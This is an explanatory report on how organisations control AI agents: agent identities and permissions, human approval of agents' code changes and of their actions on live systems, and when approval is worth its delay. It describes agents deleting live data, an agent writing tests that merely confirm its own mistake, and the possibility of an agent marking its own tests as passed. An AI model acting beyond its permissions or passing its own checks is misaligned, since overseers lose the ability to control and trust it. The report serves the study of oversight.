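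### How many organisations give agents their own permissions

Probably between a third and two thirds of organisations have permissions or identities set up specifically for agents, depending on what counts. The low figure comes from *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, sponsored the report. The survey covered 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026 (Help Net Security, *Who owns AI agent access?*, 2026).

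In that survey, 36% of organisations gave agents a dedicated identity, 52% used the identity of an application or workload, 43% used shared accounts and 31% let agents operate under a person's identity. Respondents could choose several answers, so the 36% includes organisations that also run some agents under a shared account. The survey counted organisations, not agents, so it doesn't support the report's conclusion that most agents borrow an identity.

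An agent with its own identity can still have far too many rights. Help Net Security reports that most organisations based access on predefined automation logic or the requester's permissions rather than the agent's own permissions. In Baron's report, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, and only 22% said they applied their access rules to agents very consistently.

The highest figure comes from a Semperis survey of 1,100 organisations, in which 65% fully register, authenticate and authorise AI identities in a formal system, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Most Organizations Now Use AI Agents for Sensitive Security Tasks*. Registration is a weaker requirement than a set of permissions designed for the agent. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), fewer than half of over 300 security executives were confident that they knew where their agents are,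 what they can access or what they may do. Semperis and Okta both sell identity software.

Short-lived credentials seem to be less common than separate identities. Only 20% of the organisations in Baron's report replaced agents' credentials continuously or for each use, another 17% did so daily or weekly, and a third of respondents didn't know. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that 92% of organisations don't rotate machine credentials every 90 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*. The 92% must include organisations that rotate some of their credentials, since only 59% rotate fewer than half each quarter and 15% don't know.

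Policies are much more common than enforcement. In a survey by Delinea, another identity security vendor, 99.7% of IT and security leaders had a formal policy on the data agents may access, but only about 51% of organisations checked access against policy in real time, and 42% could not automatically remove an agent's access when its session ended. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) adds that real-time enforcement was lowest in deployment pipelines and Kubernetes environments. Agents are most likely to change production systems in those environments.

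Teams may also find permissions harder to write than other controls. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey in which 1,100 IT and security decision-makers named their two main controls for AI. Only about a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, which ranked last, although most agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. An executive at the security company Illumio says this is because teams postpone the restrictions until they understand the agent better, and then rarely return to them. Roughly three in ten organisations in the survey would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment with nobody checking its work. For those organisations, permissions may be the only control that acts before a change takes effect.

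### A permitted deletion of the wrong database

An agent can make a serious mistake even when all its permissions work correctly. Suppose a company labels databases "temporary" when engineers create them for tests, and an agent deletes any that nobody has connected to for 14 days. It could delete one that is still needed. CNCF predicts similar agents that would find and remove idle development environments on their own.

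An engineer created one of these databases months ago to try out new billing reports. The finance team now uses it at the end of every month, but nobody changed the label. On the 20th, the agent finds that the database has been idle for 20 days and requests its deletion.

| Restriction | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whether the request comes from the cleanup agent | It does |
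| Credential | Whether the token is still valid and covers deleting temporary databases | Valid for 12 more minutes, and covers it |
| Sandbox | Whether the agent is contacting a permitted address | The database service is on the list |
| Interface | Whether "delete temporary database" is an available operation | It is |
| Policy rule | Whether the label says "temporary" and the database has been idle for 14 days | Both are true |
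| Step and spending limits | Whether the agent has exceeded 10 steps or $1 | It is on step 6 and has spent a few cents |

Suppose an agent deletes a database, and the finance team discovers the loss at the end of the month. Agents have deleted live data in practice. Read-only access would have prevented the deletion, but the agent could not then have done its job.

The checks covered the label and the idle time, but not whether anybody still needed the data. The agent's permissions also wouldn't prevent a mistake if an engineer asked it to delete one test database and it confused the name with another, because it is allowed to delete both.

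The company could extend the idle period to 45 days, which would prevent this mistake but not protect a database that people use once a quarter. A better rule would require the agent to back up the database first, or to disable it for some weeks before deleting it. Either would make the mistake recoverable without anyone having to predict its cause. The existing permissions already protected the main customer database, which the agent could not have deleted because it has no "temporary" label.

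An approval gate might not have helped much. An engineer could easily have approved a request to delete a temporary database that had been idle for 20 days. The gate would have prevented the loss only if the reviewer knew about the finance team or checked who had used the database.

### Whether permissions can replace approval

IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) argues that when agents make thousands of decisions a day, "control can no longer hinge on human approval gates". It recommends building controls into the system, including what agents can access, when they must stop and how people can audit their decisions. IBM, which sells software for governing AI, based the report on a survey of 2,000 technology executives that it conducted with Oxford Economics between January and April 2026.

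The main argument is that agents will make too many decisions for people to review each one. IBM's respondents expect to have an average of 1,661 agents by 2027. (IBM calls this a 38% increase, which is hard to reconcile with its figures of 60% to 87% growth across regions.) At 100 decisions per agent per day, which IBM considers a low estimate, those agents would make 166,100 decisions a day. If each took 30 seconds to approve, the organisation would need about 173 people approving decisions full-time, eight hours a day.

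But most of an agent's decisions, such as which log to read or which query to run next, are not changes to production systems. If 1% of the decisions were changes that needed approval, reviewing them would take about 14 hours of work a day, or two people, by the same calculation. Even at five minutes per change, it would take about 17 people, which is costly but feasible for companies that average 33,500 employees. IBM's argument is therefore much stronger against approving every decision than against approving a small number of risky changes.

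IBM also reports that organisations with what it calls orchestrated control deploy 16 times as many agents as those relying on manual governance, and have 18% higher operating margins. IBM warns that such relationships are associations and don't prove cause. The figures also can't be used to test the claim about approval gates, because IBM measured governance by seven features, including access controls, monitoring, rollback and the ability to override an agent. An organisation could have all seven and still require a person to approve each database change.

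CNCF's January 2026 article argues instead that manual review remains crucial for "accountability and holistic risk assessment", which it says only human judgement can provide. The article is a forecast based on conversations with engineering teams and industry signals, not on measurements. It expects agents to write a risk report before each review, with a score and a recommendation to proceed or stop. This would save reviewers time, but a reviewer who sees only the agent's report may repeat its mistakes.

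Both positions keep a role for people, so they are closer than they first appear. CNCF reserves manual review for high-risk, complex or financial decisions and would give agents nearly full autonomy over routine provisioning, rule enforcement and recovery. The IBM Institute for Business Value wants risk teams to define what triggers a review and when an agent must escalate. Under either approach, the cleanup agent would probably have deleted the finance team's database without asking.

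Accountability is the weaker of CNCF's two reasons for approving individual changes, because an organisation can hold a person accountable for everything an agent does without requiring anybody to approve each change. IBM's report recommends that every agent have an owner before it goes into production. The Illumio executive quoted by Zorz would give that responsibility to the business leader who approved the use of the agent.

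The argument about overall risk is stronger, because a policy rule usually checks one change against conditions written earlier. A person can also consider that the finance team closes its books tomorrow or that three other teams are changing the same system today. Engineers can write rules for some of these circumstances once they have seen them matter. Until then, approval is most valuable for changes that are hard to reverse and depend on facts outside the system, if the reviewer knows those facts.

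## Human approval of code changes

Approval is easiest to require for code changes, because the repository can block a merge until someone approves it. How well this controls an agent depends on which approval rules a team has turned on and how closely the reviewer reads the change.

### From proposal to deployment

GitHub, a code-hosting service, sells an agent called Copilot cloud agent. When a developer assigns it a task, the agent writes code on a branch, a set of edits kept separate from the main version, and it can send code only to that branch. By default, it also scans its work for security flaws, exposed passwords and risky dependencies, gets a review from GitHub's AI code reviewer, and tries to fix any problems found. It presents the result as a draft pull request (GitHub's name for a merge request). GitHub does not let the agent mark the draft as ready for review, approve it or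 merge it, so a person has to do these things.

The team's automated tests run next. On GitHub they run in workflows, which are scripts that may have access to secrets such as passwords and keys for the team's systems. By default, no workflow runs on the agent's code until someone with write access to the repository clicks "Approve and run workflows". That person is meant to check first that the code is safe to run, especially if it changes the workflow files. Waiting for approval also delays the test results. Administrators can now turn off the approval requirement with a setting GitHub announced in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). GitHub warns that unreviewed code could then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

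A reviewer reads and approves the change, but the repository requires this only if an administrator has protected the main branch and chosen to require approvals. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a new protection rule by default only stops people from deleting the branch or overwriting its history. Administrators can also require approvals and passing tests. Private repositories on GitHub's free plan cannot have protected branches.

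A team can require a second approval between merging and deployment. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* explains that a team can list up to six people or groups as reviewers for its live environment, and the deployment waits until one of them approves. This reviewer can consider things the code reviewer could not have known, such as an outage that began after the code review.

| Check | Default | What can happen under the default |
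|---|---|---|
| The agent scans its own code | On | The agent may fix some flaws before anybody reads the code |
| Tests wait for a person's permission | On | Nobody learns the test results until somebody clicks |
| A person must merge the agent's work | On | The agent cannot add its code to the main version alone |
| Somebody must approve before merging | Off | The person who assigned the task can merge without a second opinion |
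| Tests must pass before merging | Off | A person can merge code that fails its tests |
| New commits cancel an earlier approval | Off | Code added after the approval can go in unread |
| The rules also bind administrators | Off | An administrator can merge without approval |
| Somebody must approve a deployment | Off | Merged code can go live as soon as the pipeline runs |
| Whoever starts a deployment may not approve it | Off | A listed reviewer can release their own change |

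Required tests are also weaker than they sound. GitHub accepts a check that the pipeline skipped as if it had passed. Unless the team specifies which program must report a result, any person or program with write access can report it. GitHub's own agent can do little more than push code to its branch, but a team that gives another agent a general-purpose account with write access may be letting it mark its own tests as passed.

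### Whether the person who started the agent may approve its work

According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when a repository requires approvals, developers' own approval of a pull request they asked Copilot for does not count towards the required number, and another reviewer must approve it. When the agent runs on a schedule or in response to an event, GitHub attributes the work to whoever set up the automation, and that person cannot approve it, so separation of duties is preserved in both cases.

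GitHub lists human review before merging among the agent's built-in protections, but if the repository does not require approvals, the developer who assigned the task can mark the draft pull request as ready and merge it without reading it.

Administrators can also exempt the agent from selected rules that still apply to people, an option introduced in GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025). GitHub's example was a rule requiring signed commits, which the agent could not satisfy at the time. According to the current documentation, the agent now signs its commits. In its advice to large customers, GitHub calls exempting agents' changes from existing checks an "anti-pattern" and says the built-in protections "are not sufficient on their own". It recommends requiring independent review and naming code owners, people who must approve any change to particular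 files.

The second reviewer no longer has to be a person, either. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a feature, off by default, that lets an approval from the company's AI reviewer count towards the required number of approvals.

A listed reviewer can still approve a deployment they started themselves, unless the team forbids it. GitHub's *Actions* (2023) added the option to forbid this. Under the default, such a reviewer could ask an agent for a change, get a colleague to approve the code, and then release it alone at a bad time.

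GitHub can apply its special rules only to agents it recognises. When an agent runs on a developer's laptop and uses the developer's account, the pull request looks like any other. The developer still cannot approve it, because GitHub treats the developer as the author. But a colleague reviewing it may not know that an agent wrote it, and may assume that the developer can explain every line.

### How often changes merge without a review

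The most widely quoted figure comes from Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which found that 31.3% more pull requests merged with no review by either a person or an AI as teams adopted AI tools. Faros, which sells software for analysing engineering data, used about two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams, with the analysis running to March 2026. It compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use.

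The 31.3% increase is relative, and it is unclear whether it applies to the number of unreviewed merges or to their share of all merges. Suppose a team used to merge 100 pull requests a quarter, 10 of them unreviewed. If the share grew by 31.3%, it would now be 13.1%. If the number grew by 31.3% while total merges grew by 16.2%, Faros' figure for merges per developer, the share would be about 11.3%. Either would be a real deterioration, but a much smaller one than if 31% of all merges now went unreviewed.

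The comparison also has no control group. Teams mostly used AI least at the start of the two-year period and most at the end, so the effect of AI can't be separated from the effects of other changes in that time, such as layoffs or reorganisations. Fewer than 1% of the pull requests came from agents acting without a person to start them. The finding is therefore mainly about developers who use AI tools and open pull requests themselves, and is weak evidence of how teams treat an autonomous agent's work.

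The median time pull requests spent in review rose by 441.5%, and comments per pull request rose by 25%, although AI reviewers probably wrote some of the comments. Some changes seem to have waited much longer for review while others skipped it. In *Ten takeaways from the AI Engineering Report 2026*, Faros says it is more likely that reviewers can't keep up than that teams chose to bypass review, but it did not measure the cause.

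Faros also describes these merges as code "entering production without oversight", but a team may still have a deployment gate after the merge. In the roughly 10% of the dataset with deployment records, weekly deployments fell by about 11%.

In public repositories, pull requests co-authored with AI merged faster, and with fewer recorded comments and reviews, than those people wrote alone, according to a finding by Gao and colleagues cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026). *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, reports matching results and finds that 79.0% of merged pull requests that a person wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

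The contrast was sharpest for developers who owned relatively little of a project's code. When they worked with AI, their merged pull requests received 0.03 reviews on average and took 0.62 days to merge. Without AI, pull requests from developers in the same group received 4.76 reviews and took 1.82 days. One would expect projects to review work most closely when it comes from the people who know them least, so this is worrying if AI is the cause. But developers who credit an AI co-author could instead be concentrated in projects that review very little, or could be making smaller changes.

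Comparisons within the same projects support that suspicion, because they show much smaller differences. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, on average, 34.5% of a project's agent-written pull requests merged without human review, compared with 30.5% of its human-written ones. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71% of agents' pull requests received some kind of review, a slightly higher share than for people's.

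However, 58% of the agent-written pull requests that had a review were reviewed only by agents. Together, the two percentages imply that a person left a recorded review on only about 30% of all the agents' pull requests. Even that figure overstates independent scrutiny, because 26% of the human comments were commands steering an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests.

### A gate that binds agents more than people

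An overall merge rate can hide how differently a project treats agents and people. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which studies fixes for slow software, examined five repositories in which almost all the agent-written pull requests came from Devin, a commercial coding agent. Maintainers merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of people's. Someone other than the author had reviewed or commented on 89% of the agents' pull requests and 95% of people's.

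The difference in merge rates arose mainly among pull requests that nobody else had approved. Approved pull requests were merged at similar rates, 95% for agents and 96% for people. Only 12% of the agents' unapproved pull requests were merged, compared with 61% of people's, and most of the merged human ones had been merged by their own authors. If the agents' unapproved pull requests had been merged as often as people's, the agents' overall merge rate would have been about 73% rather than 41%.

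The repository of Airbyte, a data-transfer software company, is an extreme case. People merged 136 of their own 162 pull requests there without anyone else's approval, while only 8 of the agents' 169 merged unapproved. In what amounts to a small natural experiment in a second repository, the same code deletion merged when a person proposed it but stalled at the approval stage when a bot account did.

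A project can require approval of agents' changes in practice without having any policy about agents. Its developers usually merge their own work, but an agent that cannot merge has to wait for someone to do it. Agents are then treated more strictly than people, though this may have little to do with concern about agents. If the agent worked through a developer's account, that developer could presumably merge its code at once.

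Of these studies, the closest to production systems covers infrastructure as code, the files that define servers, networks and databases. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared about 199,000 human pull requests with about 39,000 from agents, and separated disclosed from undisclosed agents. Within the same repository, and after adjusting for size, tool and month, undisclosed agents' pull requests were 4.0 percentage points less likely to merge than people's, and disclosed agents' were 10.4 points less likely. Without these controls, undisclosed agents had the highest merge rate, at 87.4%, compared with 78.9% for people and 76.3% for disclosed agents.

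The reversal suggests that undisclosed agents work mostly in repositories that accept nearly every change. The penalty may be larger for disclosed agents because maintainers are stricter when they know an agent wrote the change. But the larger penalty would also appear if people disclosed agents mainly when the tasks were harder or the agents weaker, and merge rates alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

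Reviews of agents' work can also take longer once they begin. Zhong and colleagues analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), an overview of this research.

### Why a missing review does not prove that nobody looked

GitHub records a review only when somebody submits one, so its records can miss other human checks. A maintainer who reads every line of a pull request before merging it leaves the same record as one who merges it immediately. Colleagues may also have discussed the change in a call or a chat channel, and a developer may have read and corrected the agent's code on their own machine before the pull request existed.

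This last possibility may explain some large differences between products. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 merged pull requests written by agents. In 79.1% of them, there was no exchange of feedback and no commit from a reviewer. Feedback or reviewer commits appeared in 29 of 49 pull requests from GitHub's Copilot, but in only 1 of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Developers using Codex are unlikely to be that much more careless, and they may make more of their corrections before opening the pull request. The 79.1% also doesn't measure how many changes went unreviewed, because a reviewer who approves a good change on first reading leaves no feedback or commits.

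A person may have read and merged an agent's pull request even if no review was recorded. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* sampled 230 merged agent-written pull requests from May and June 2026 and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer apart from the author. Amplifying takes a low review rate combined with a high merge rate to mean that the agent merged its own work. But 21.7% of the Copilot pull requests had no such reviewer, and GitHub does not let its agent merge anything, so a person presumably merged them, possibly after reading them. The figures for each product are also rough, because the 230 pull requests are divided among six agents.

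It is also hard to decide who counts as a reviewer. If the agent is considered the author, the developer who gave it the task counts as an independent reviewer, and independent review is more common than it was for human-written code. But independent review has fallen sharply if the agent is considered a tool, because that developer is then checking their own work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* describes both readings and concludes that the data cannot show which is right. GitHub's approval rule treats the agent as a tool and does not count the requester's approval. That seems safer for production changes, because a developer who has misunderstood the problem will probably give the agent the wrong task and then think the result looks right.

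### What developers do when they review an agent's work

The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues with 17 developers, held in July and August 2025, cover the part of the work that repository data misses. They found four forms of oversight:

- *A priori control* is setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task, such as a list of things it may never delete.
- *Co-planning* means agreeing on a design with the agent and dividing the work into small pieces that a person can test separately.
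- *Real-time monitoring* is watching the agent work and stopping it if it goes wrong. Participants rarely did this, partly because their tasks were short.
- *Post hoc review* is checking the code once the agent has finished, and it was the form they discussed most. It often happens before the code merges, so it can be part of an approval gate.

Only the last of these would normally appear in a pull request, and only if the developer did it there. A developer who spent an hour on the design and read each piece as it arrived might merge the final version with no recorded review, yet understand it better than a colleague who approved it in two minutes.

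Participants found reviewing hard for two main reasons. First, there was a lot of code, and because they had not written it, they had to work out its logic from scratch. One participant spent a long time trying to change a font size because the surrounding code was unfamiliar. Second, when a developer asks the agent to fix one fault, the agent may also change other parts of the code, so the developer has to read everything again. This suggests that each of the extra review rounds Zhong and colleagues counted could take more effort than a round on a colleague's work.

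How carefully participants read code depended on what it was for. One participant, who worked on part of a larger system, said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Dividing attention this way is sensible as long as the prototype doesn't go into production.

For code that mattered more, many participants still relied on shortcuts. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some skimmed function names or the agent's own summary. When the subject was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent. One participant had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and that the code "looked legit". In a repository, his review would count as thorough, but he didn't know Go well enough to spot mistakes that an experienced Go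 programmer would have seen.

The shortcut that matters most for approval gates is accepting passing tests instead of reading the code. Participants reasonably pointed out that test results are much quicker to check and that a failed test shows where the problem is. One participant argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the designer wanted.

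The argument depends on a condition that teams rarely meet, and agents often write the tests as well. Suppose an agent has to make a service give up on a slow database after 30 seconds. It sets the limit to 30, but the software counts in milliseconds. If the agent also writes a test confirming that the limit is 30, the test passes, and in production the service gives up on every query that takes longer than 30 milliseconds. Somebody who knew the software could spot the mistake by reading one line. A reviewer who saw only the passing test would approve the change, and the gate would record two successful checks even though both relied on the same test, which repeated the agent's misunderstanding.

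Asking reviewers to be more careful with AI-written code may not be enough. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as written by a language model but did not review it more thoroughly overall, regardless of their intentions.

Dhanorkar and colleagues note that their participants gave agents relatively small tasks, which made the results easier to check. Larger changes would probably lead reviewers to take more shortcuts, and Faros found that the average pull request grew by 51.3% as teams moved from low to high AI use. A team can counter this by limiting the size of an agent's pull requests and having someone other than the agent write the tests a change must pass before merging.

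## Human approval of actions on running systems

A pull request can usually wait overnight for a reviewer, but an agent that repairs running systems often works during an outage, when waiting prolongs the failure. The repository also shows a reviewer the exact change and keeps a history for restoring the old version, whereas for a direct command the operations product has to provide both.

### From diagnosis to execution

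The agent first investigates using read access. Unless its team wants engineers to make the repair themselves, it then proposes an action.

The agent's proposal has to specify the exact change, such as "raise the connection limit on the orders database from 100 to 300", because "increase database capacity" could mean several changes with different risks. The reviewer also needs the reason for the action and a way to undo it. AWS says the plans from its DevOps Agent include the repair, a way to check that it worked and a way to revert it. Since July 2026, users have also been able to refine a proposal before applying it, according to AWS's *What's new*.

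Wazuh, which makes security monitoring software, describes a Manual mode in *Changes and approvals* that pauses the agent's run until an administrator chooses "Approve and apply" or "Dismiss without applying". If the environment has several machines, the proposal states which one the command would run on.

Approval requests have to go to designated people. In Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, this means anyone with the agent's administrator role. An older AWS tool for scripted repairs can be stricter, because it lets customers list up to ten approvers and require approval from several of them, although one is enough by default.

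A request that nobody answers should expire without any change to the system. The older AWS tool waits seven days by default. Sonrai Security's product, which handles cloud permission requests from people, notifies the next level of approvers after an hour and lets the request expire after 24 hours. Both are far too slow for an outage, when a team would probably want to alert a second engineer within minutes.

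The system that executes an action should enforce the limits of the person's approval, rather than rely on the model to keep track of them. AWS does this with temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation on the approved resources, so AWS would reject any other command. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested the feature on two faults from an AWS demonstration. The first was a missing firewall rule that cut an application off from its database. The agent proposed restoring the rule, but the product blocked the repair because AWS's list of supported actions did not include it, although AWS's command reference uses the same operation as an example of what an approval can name. The second was a missing network route. Takayama approved the agent's request to add the route, and the application recovered once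 the agent had done so.

The approval and the list of supported actions matter because the agent's underlying permissions can be very broad. The ready-made policy that Takayama used allows almost everything except managing accounts, identities and credentials. AWS also refuses some operations even after a person has approved them. These include deleting resources, which AWS expects operators to do with their own credentials.

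However, one approval can cover more than one change. According to the AWS console, every change needs the customer's approval, but AWS's command reference allows an approval to be used once or reused for up to four hours. An approval can also name a pattern that matches many resources. AWS's *ApprovalAction* gives "Approve Exact" and "Approve Broader" as examples of button labels. An operator who chooses the broader option during an outage in effect pre-approves matching changes for a few hours.

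The record of an approval may also omit the reason for it. AWS says its logs attribute every approval and action to the operator who approved it, but the command that records the decision ignores a written reason unless the decision is a rejection. Somebody investigating a bad change would have to ask the operator why they approved it.

### When the system changes before the action runs

An approval can match the command exactly and still be out of date. Suppose that at 14:00 an agent proposes raising a database's connection limit from 100 to 300, and an engineer checks that the machine has enough memory. At 14:10 a colleague moves the database to a smaller machine under the same name. The engineer approves the request at 14:20. The operation and resource still match the proposal, so the program runs the command, and the smaller machine runs out of memory.

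The rollback can be out of date too. If the colleague had instead raised the limit to 200 at 14:10, the proposal's rollback would still set it to 100. Undoing the agent's change would then also undo the colleague's, and the connection errors would be worse than before the agent acted.

The usual protection is to recheck the assumptions just before execution. The approved action becomes "set the limit to 300 if it is still 100 and the machine still has at least 32 GB of memory". If either condition is false, the program does nothing and the agent must make a new proposal. *Agent actions and approvals*, by the documentation software company DocuWriter, describes a general version of this, in which the product rechecks the user's identity and access and the current version of the resource after approval.

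The system receiving the command is the best place for this check, because an agent may not know that its instructions are out of date. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a case in which a task passes to a second agent without the first being told, so the first keeps working on it, correctly given what it knows. To prevent this, every assignment carries a number that increases when the task is reassigned, and the target system rejects changes that carry an old number. A change with a current number must still pass the normal checks, because the number doesn't show that the change is correct.

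A recheck tests only the assumptions that somebody wrote down. A short expiry time reduces the risk from the others, because less can change in five minutes than in seven days. AWS's reusable approvals increase that risk, since an action could run nearly four hours after the approver looked at the system.

### Which products can act without approval

The documented modes of four products vary mainly in whether the agent can ever change a live system without a new decision.

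| Product | Mode or setting | What happens when the agent finds a repair |
|---|---|---|
| AWS DevOps Agent | Agent actions off (default) | The agent recommends it |
| AWS DevOps Agent | Agent actions on | The agent carries it out after an operator approves |
| Azure SRE Agent | ReadOnly | The agent never acts |
| Azure SRE Agent | Review | The agent acts after an administrator approves |
| Azure SRE Agent | Autonomous | The agent acts, then reports what it did |
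| OpsPilot Coworker | Reactive | The agent gives information when an engineer asks |
| OpsPilot Coworker | Active | The agent reports problems without being asked |
| OpsPilot Coworker | Autonomous | The agent fixes problems that match approved patterns |
| Wazuh | Manual | The agent acts after an administrator approves |

The OpsPilot entries come from *Coworker Modes*, a marketing post by the product's vendor. OpsPilot's Autonomous mode is a form of pre-approval.

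By default, AWS requires an administrator to register a role for the agent and then turn on its actions before the agent can propose a change for approval and carry it out.

Azure's defaults are harder to follow because the agent starts in Review mode, but Microsoft sets each new incident response plan and scheduled task to Autonomous. The agent-wide setting applies only where a plan or task has no mode of its own. A team could therefore see "Review" on the main settings page, create a response plan without changing its mode, and end up with an agent that repairs production systems without approval. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents.

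Tightening the agent-wide setting later does not change existing scheduled tasks, which keep their configured mode. Microsoft's programming interface prevents ordinary users from giving a scheduled task more autonomy than the agent has as a whole, but only when they create the task. An administrator who wants approvals everywhere therefore has to check every plan and task.

According to Microsoft, an Azure agent in Autonomous mode asks a user for temporary access if it lacks the permissions for a change. An autonomous agent with a read-only account therefore still has to wait for a person before changing anything.

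Microsoft and AWS both now allow their agents to do more than they did a year or so ago. In July 2025, when the Azure agent was in preview, Microsoft told users that any action it took on their behalf required their approval. In December 2025, AWS advised customers to give its agent only read permissions, and in August 2026 it added the ability to change resources. AWS customers can also make changes through a code repository. In an AWS walkthrough, a second agent takes the first agent's plan, edits files and runs commands without asking, and a developer then approves the changes by reviewing the pull request.

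### Google's conditions for autonomous action

Google has published the most detailed account of an organisation using such an agent on its own systems. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, describe how AI has changed site reliability engineering at the company. They define five levels of autonomy:

- At L0, people do everything.
- At L1, software monitors and investigates, and a person decides on the repair and carries it out.
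- At L2, software can carry out the repair, but only after a person approves it.
- At L3, software decides and acts alone in specific, well-defined situations.
- At L4, software manages a whole incident, including trying something else if the first repair fails.

Google's agent, AI Operator, is the first to respond to production alerts. It works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. The paper doesn't define "minor" precisely, but says the aim is to automate the response to routine problems such as a local shortage of capacity or a known temporary failure.

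An agent starts at L2 and moves up only for particular situations, once it has a statistically significant record of success, measured against what human experts did in past incidents. Google scores a repair as correct only if it matches the expert's in every detail, so a rollback must also specify the right program and version.

This standard does not rely on approvals, but engineers may still have accepted some of the reference answers too readily. When an engineer marks an incident as resolved, software suggests which repairs the engineer applied, and the engineer accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. Google introduced these suggestions to make labelling less tedious, but a tired engineer could accept a wrong label as easily as a wrong proposal.

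AI Operator cannot run repair scripts directly. It sends each request to a separate control system, which does a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident and checks for other actions under way. The control system also assesses the risk at that moment, because diverting traffic from a group of servers may be safe on a quiet night but dangerous at peak load. If the risk is unusually high, it downgrades the request from L3 to L2, and an engineer must approve it. Engineers can also use a "Red Button" to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones or withdraw L3 permission everywhere.

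Production systems are most likely to look abnormal during a serious outage, so the automatic downgrade will tend to make the agent wait for approval when delay does the most harm. That may still be the right choice, because an agent is more likely to misjudge an unfamiliar situation, and a mistake could spread further.

Google's figures show that an agent can be useful without acting. In a controlled comparison, engineers given an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause took 10% less time on average to mitigate an incident. Google also credits AI-generated investigation dashboards with reducing that time by about 44% for the incidents they support. It gives no comparable figure for repairs that AI Operator made alone, so it's unclear how much more time autonomous action saves.

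### When approval is worth the delay

Whether to require approval depends on a fairly simple comparison. Approval pays when

Human approval of an action is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents is greater than the combined cost of the review and the delay. That expected loss is the chance that the action is harmful, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer catches it and by the loss if it goes ahead.

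The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 0.5% of an agent's proposed changes are harmful, a reviewer catches 60% of those, and a harmful change costs $50,000. Reviewing a change then saves 0.005 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $150 on average. If a review takes $20 of an engineer's time and nothing is waiting for the change, requiring approval is clearly worth the cost.

If the same change would end an outage that costs $1,000 a minute, and the approver takes 15 minutes to respond, the delay costs $15,000, a hundred times the benefit of approval. Approval is worth its cost in this case only if it takes less than about eight seconds. The $15,000 assumes the repair would certainly have worked. If it had a 70% chance of working, the expected cost of the delay would be $10,500, still far more than the benefit.

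The loss from a harmful action varies much more than the other numbers, and it depends largely on whether somebody can reverse the action:

| Action (invented numbers) | Loss if harmful | Benefit of review | Cost of review and delay | Does approval pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting change, no outage | $50,000 | $150 | $20 | Yes |
| Same change during an outage | $50,000 | $150 | $15,020 | No |
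| Server restart during an outage | $2,000 | $6 | $15,020 | No |
| Deleting data to free disk space during an outage | $10 million | $30,000 | $15,020 | Yes |

A needless restart causes only a couple of minutes of downtime, so reviewing restarts wouldn't be worthwhile even when nothing was urgent. Deleting the only copy of customer data can cost millions, and no later check can restore it. It therefore makes sense to pre-approve reversible repairs and require approval for irreversible ones, even during an outage. AWS's refusal to let its agent delete resources fits the same logic but is stricter, because the agent can't delete them even with human approval.

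By this reasoning, Microsoft's general advice to use Review for production incidents and Autonomous for staging is too coarse. A restart in production may need less scrutiny than deleting the only copy of some test data. Microsoft also gives more specific advice to switch individual triggers to Autonomous, which allows for such differences.

The rule also gives teams a reason to request fewer approvals. If approving dozens of harmless restarts a day lowers engineers' chance of catching a bad setting change from 60% to 10%, reviewing that change is worth only $25, barely more than the review costs.

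Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that rolling a program back to its last good version becomes risky when developers have submitted dozens of changes since then, because the rollback may also remove bug fixes and security patches. They recommend switching off only the faulty part of the program instead. A team that pre-approves "roll back the last deployment" should therefore check that this still reverses only one change.

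### Granting autonomy for one type of action at a time

Teams rarely know in advance how often an agent's proposals are harmful, so they rely on its record. Once people have approved enough of its proposals for one type of repair without changing them, the team lets it make that repair without approval. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time within each class of action, and not counting evidence from one class toward another. For example, a hundred good restarts are little evidence of whether the agent can choose which data to delete.

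The class also has to be narrow enough that the actions in it carry similar risks. Restarting one of twenty identical web servers carries a different risk from restarting the main database, even if the agent uses the same command for both.

A commonly repeated threshold is that an agent should act alone only after people have approved 95% of its proposals unmodified. The number comes from a single practitioner's article, which does not measure whether the threshold works or specify a sample size. If people approved 19 of 20 proposals unmodified, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to almost 100%. The threshold also does not distinguish minor corrections, such as changing the time of a restart, from serious ones, such as stopping the agent from deleting the wrong database.

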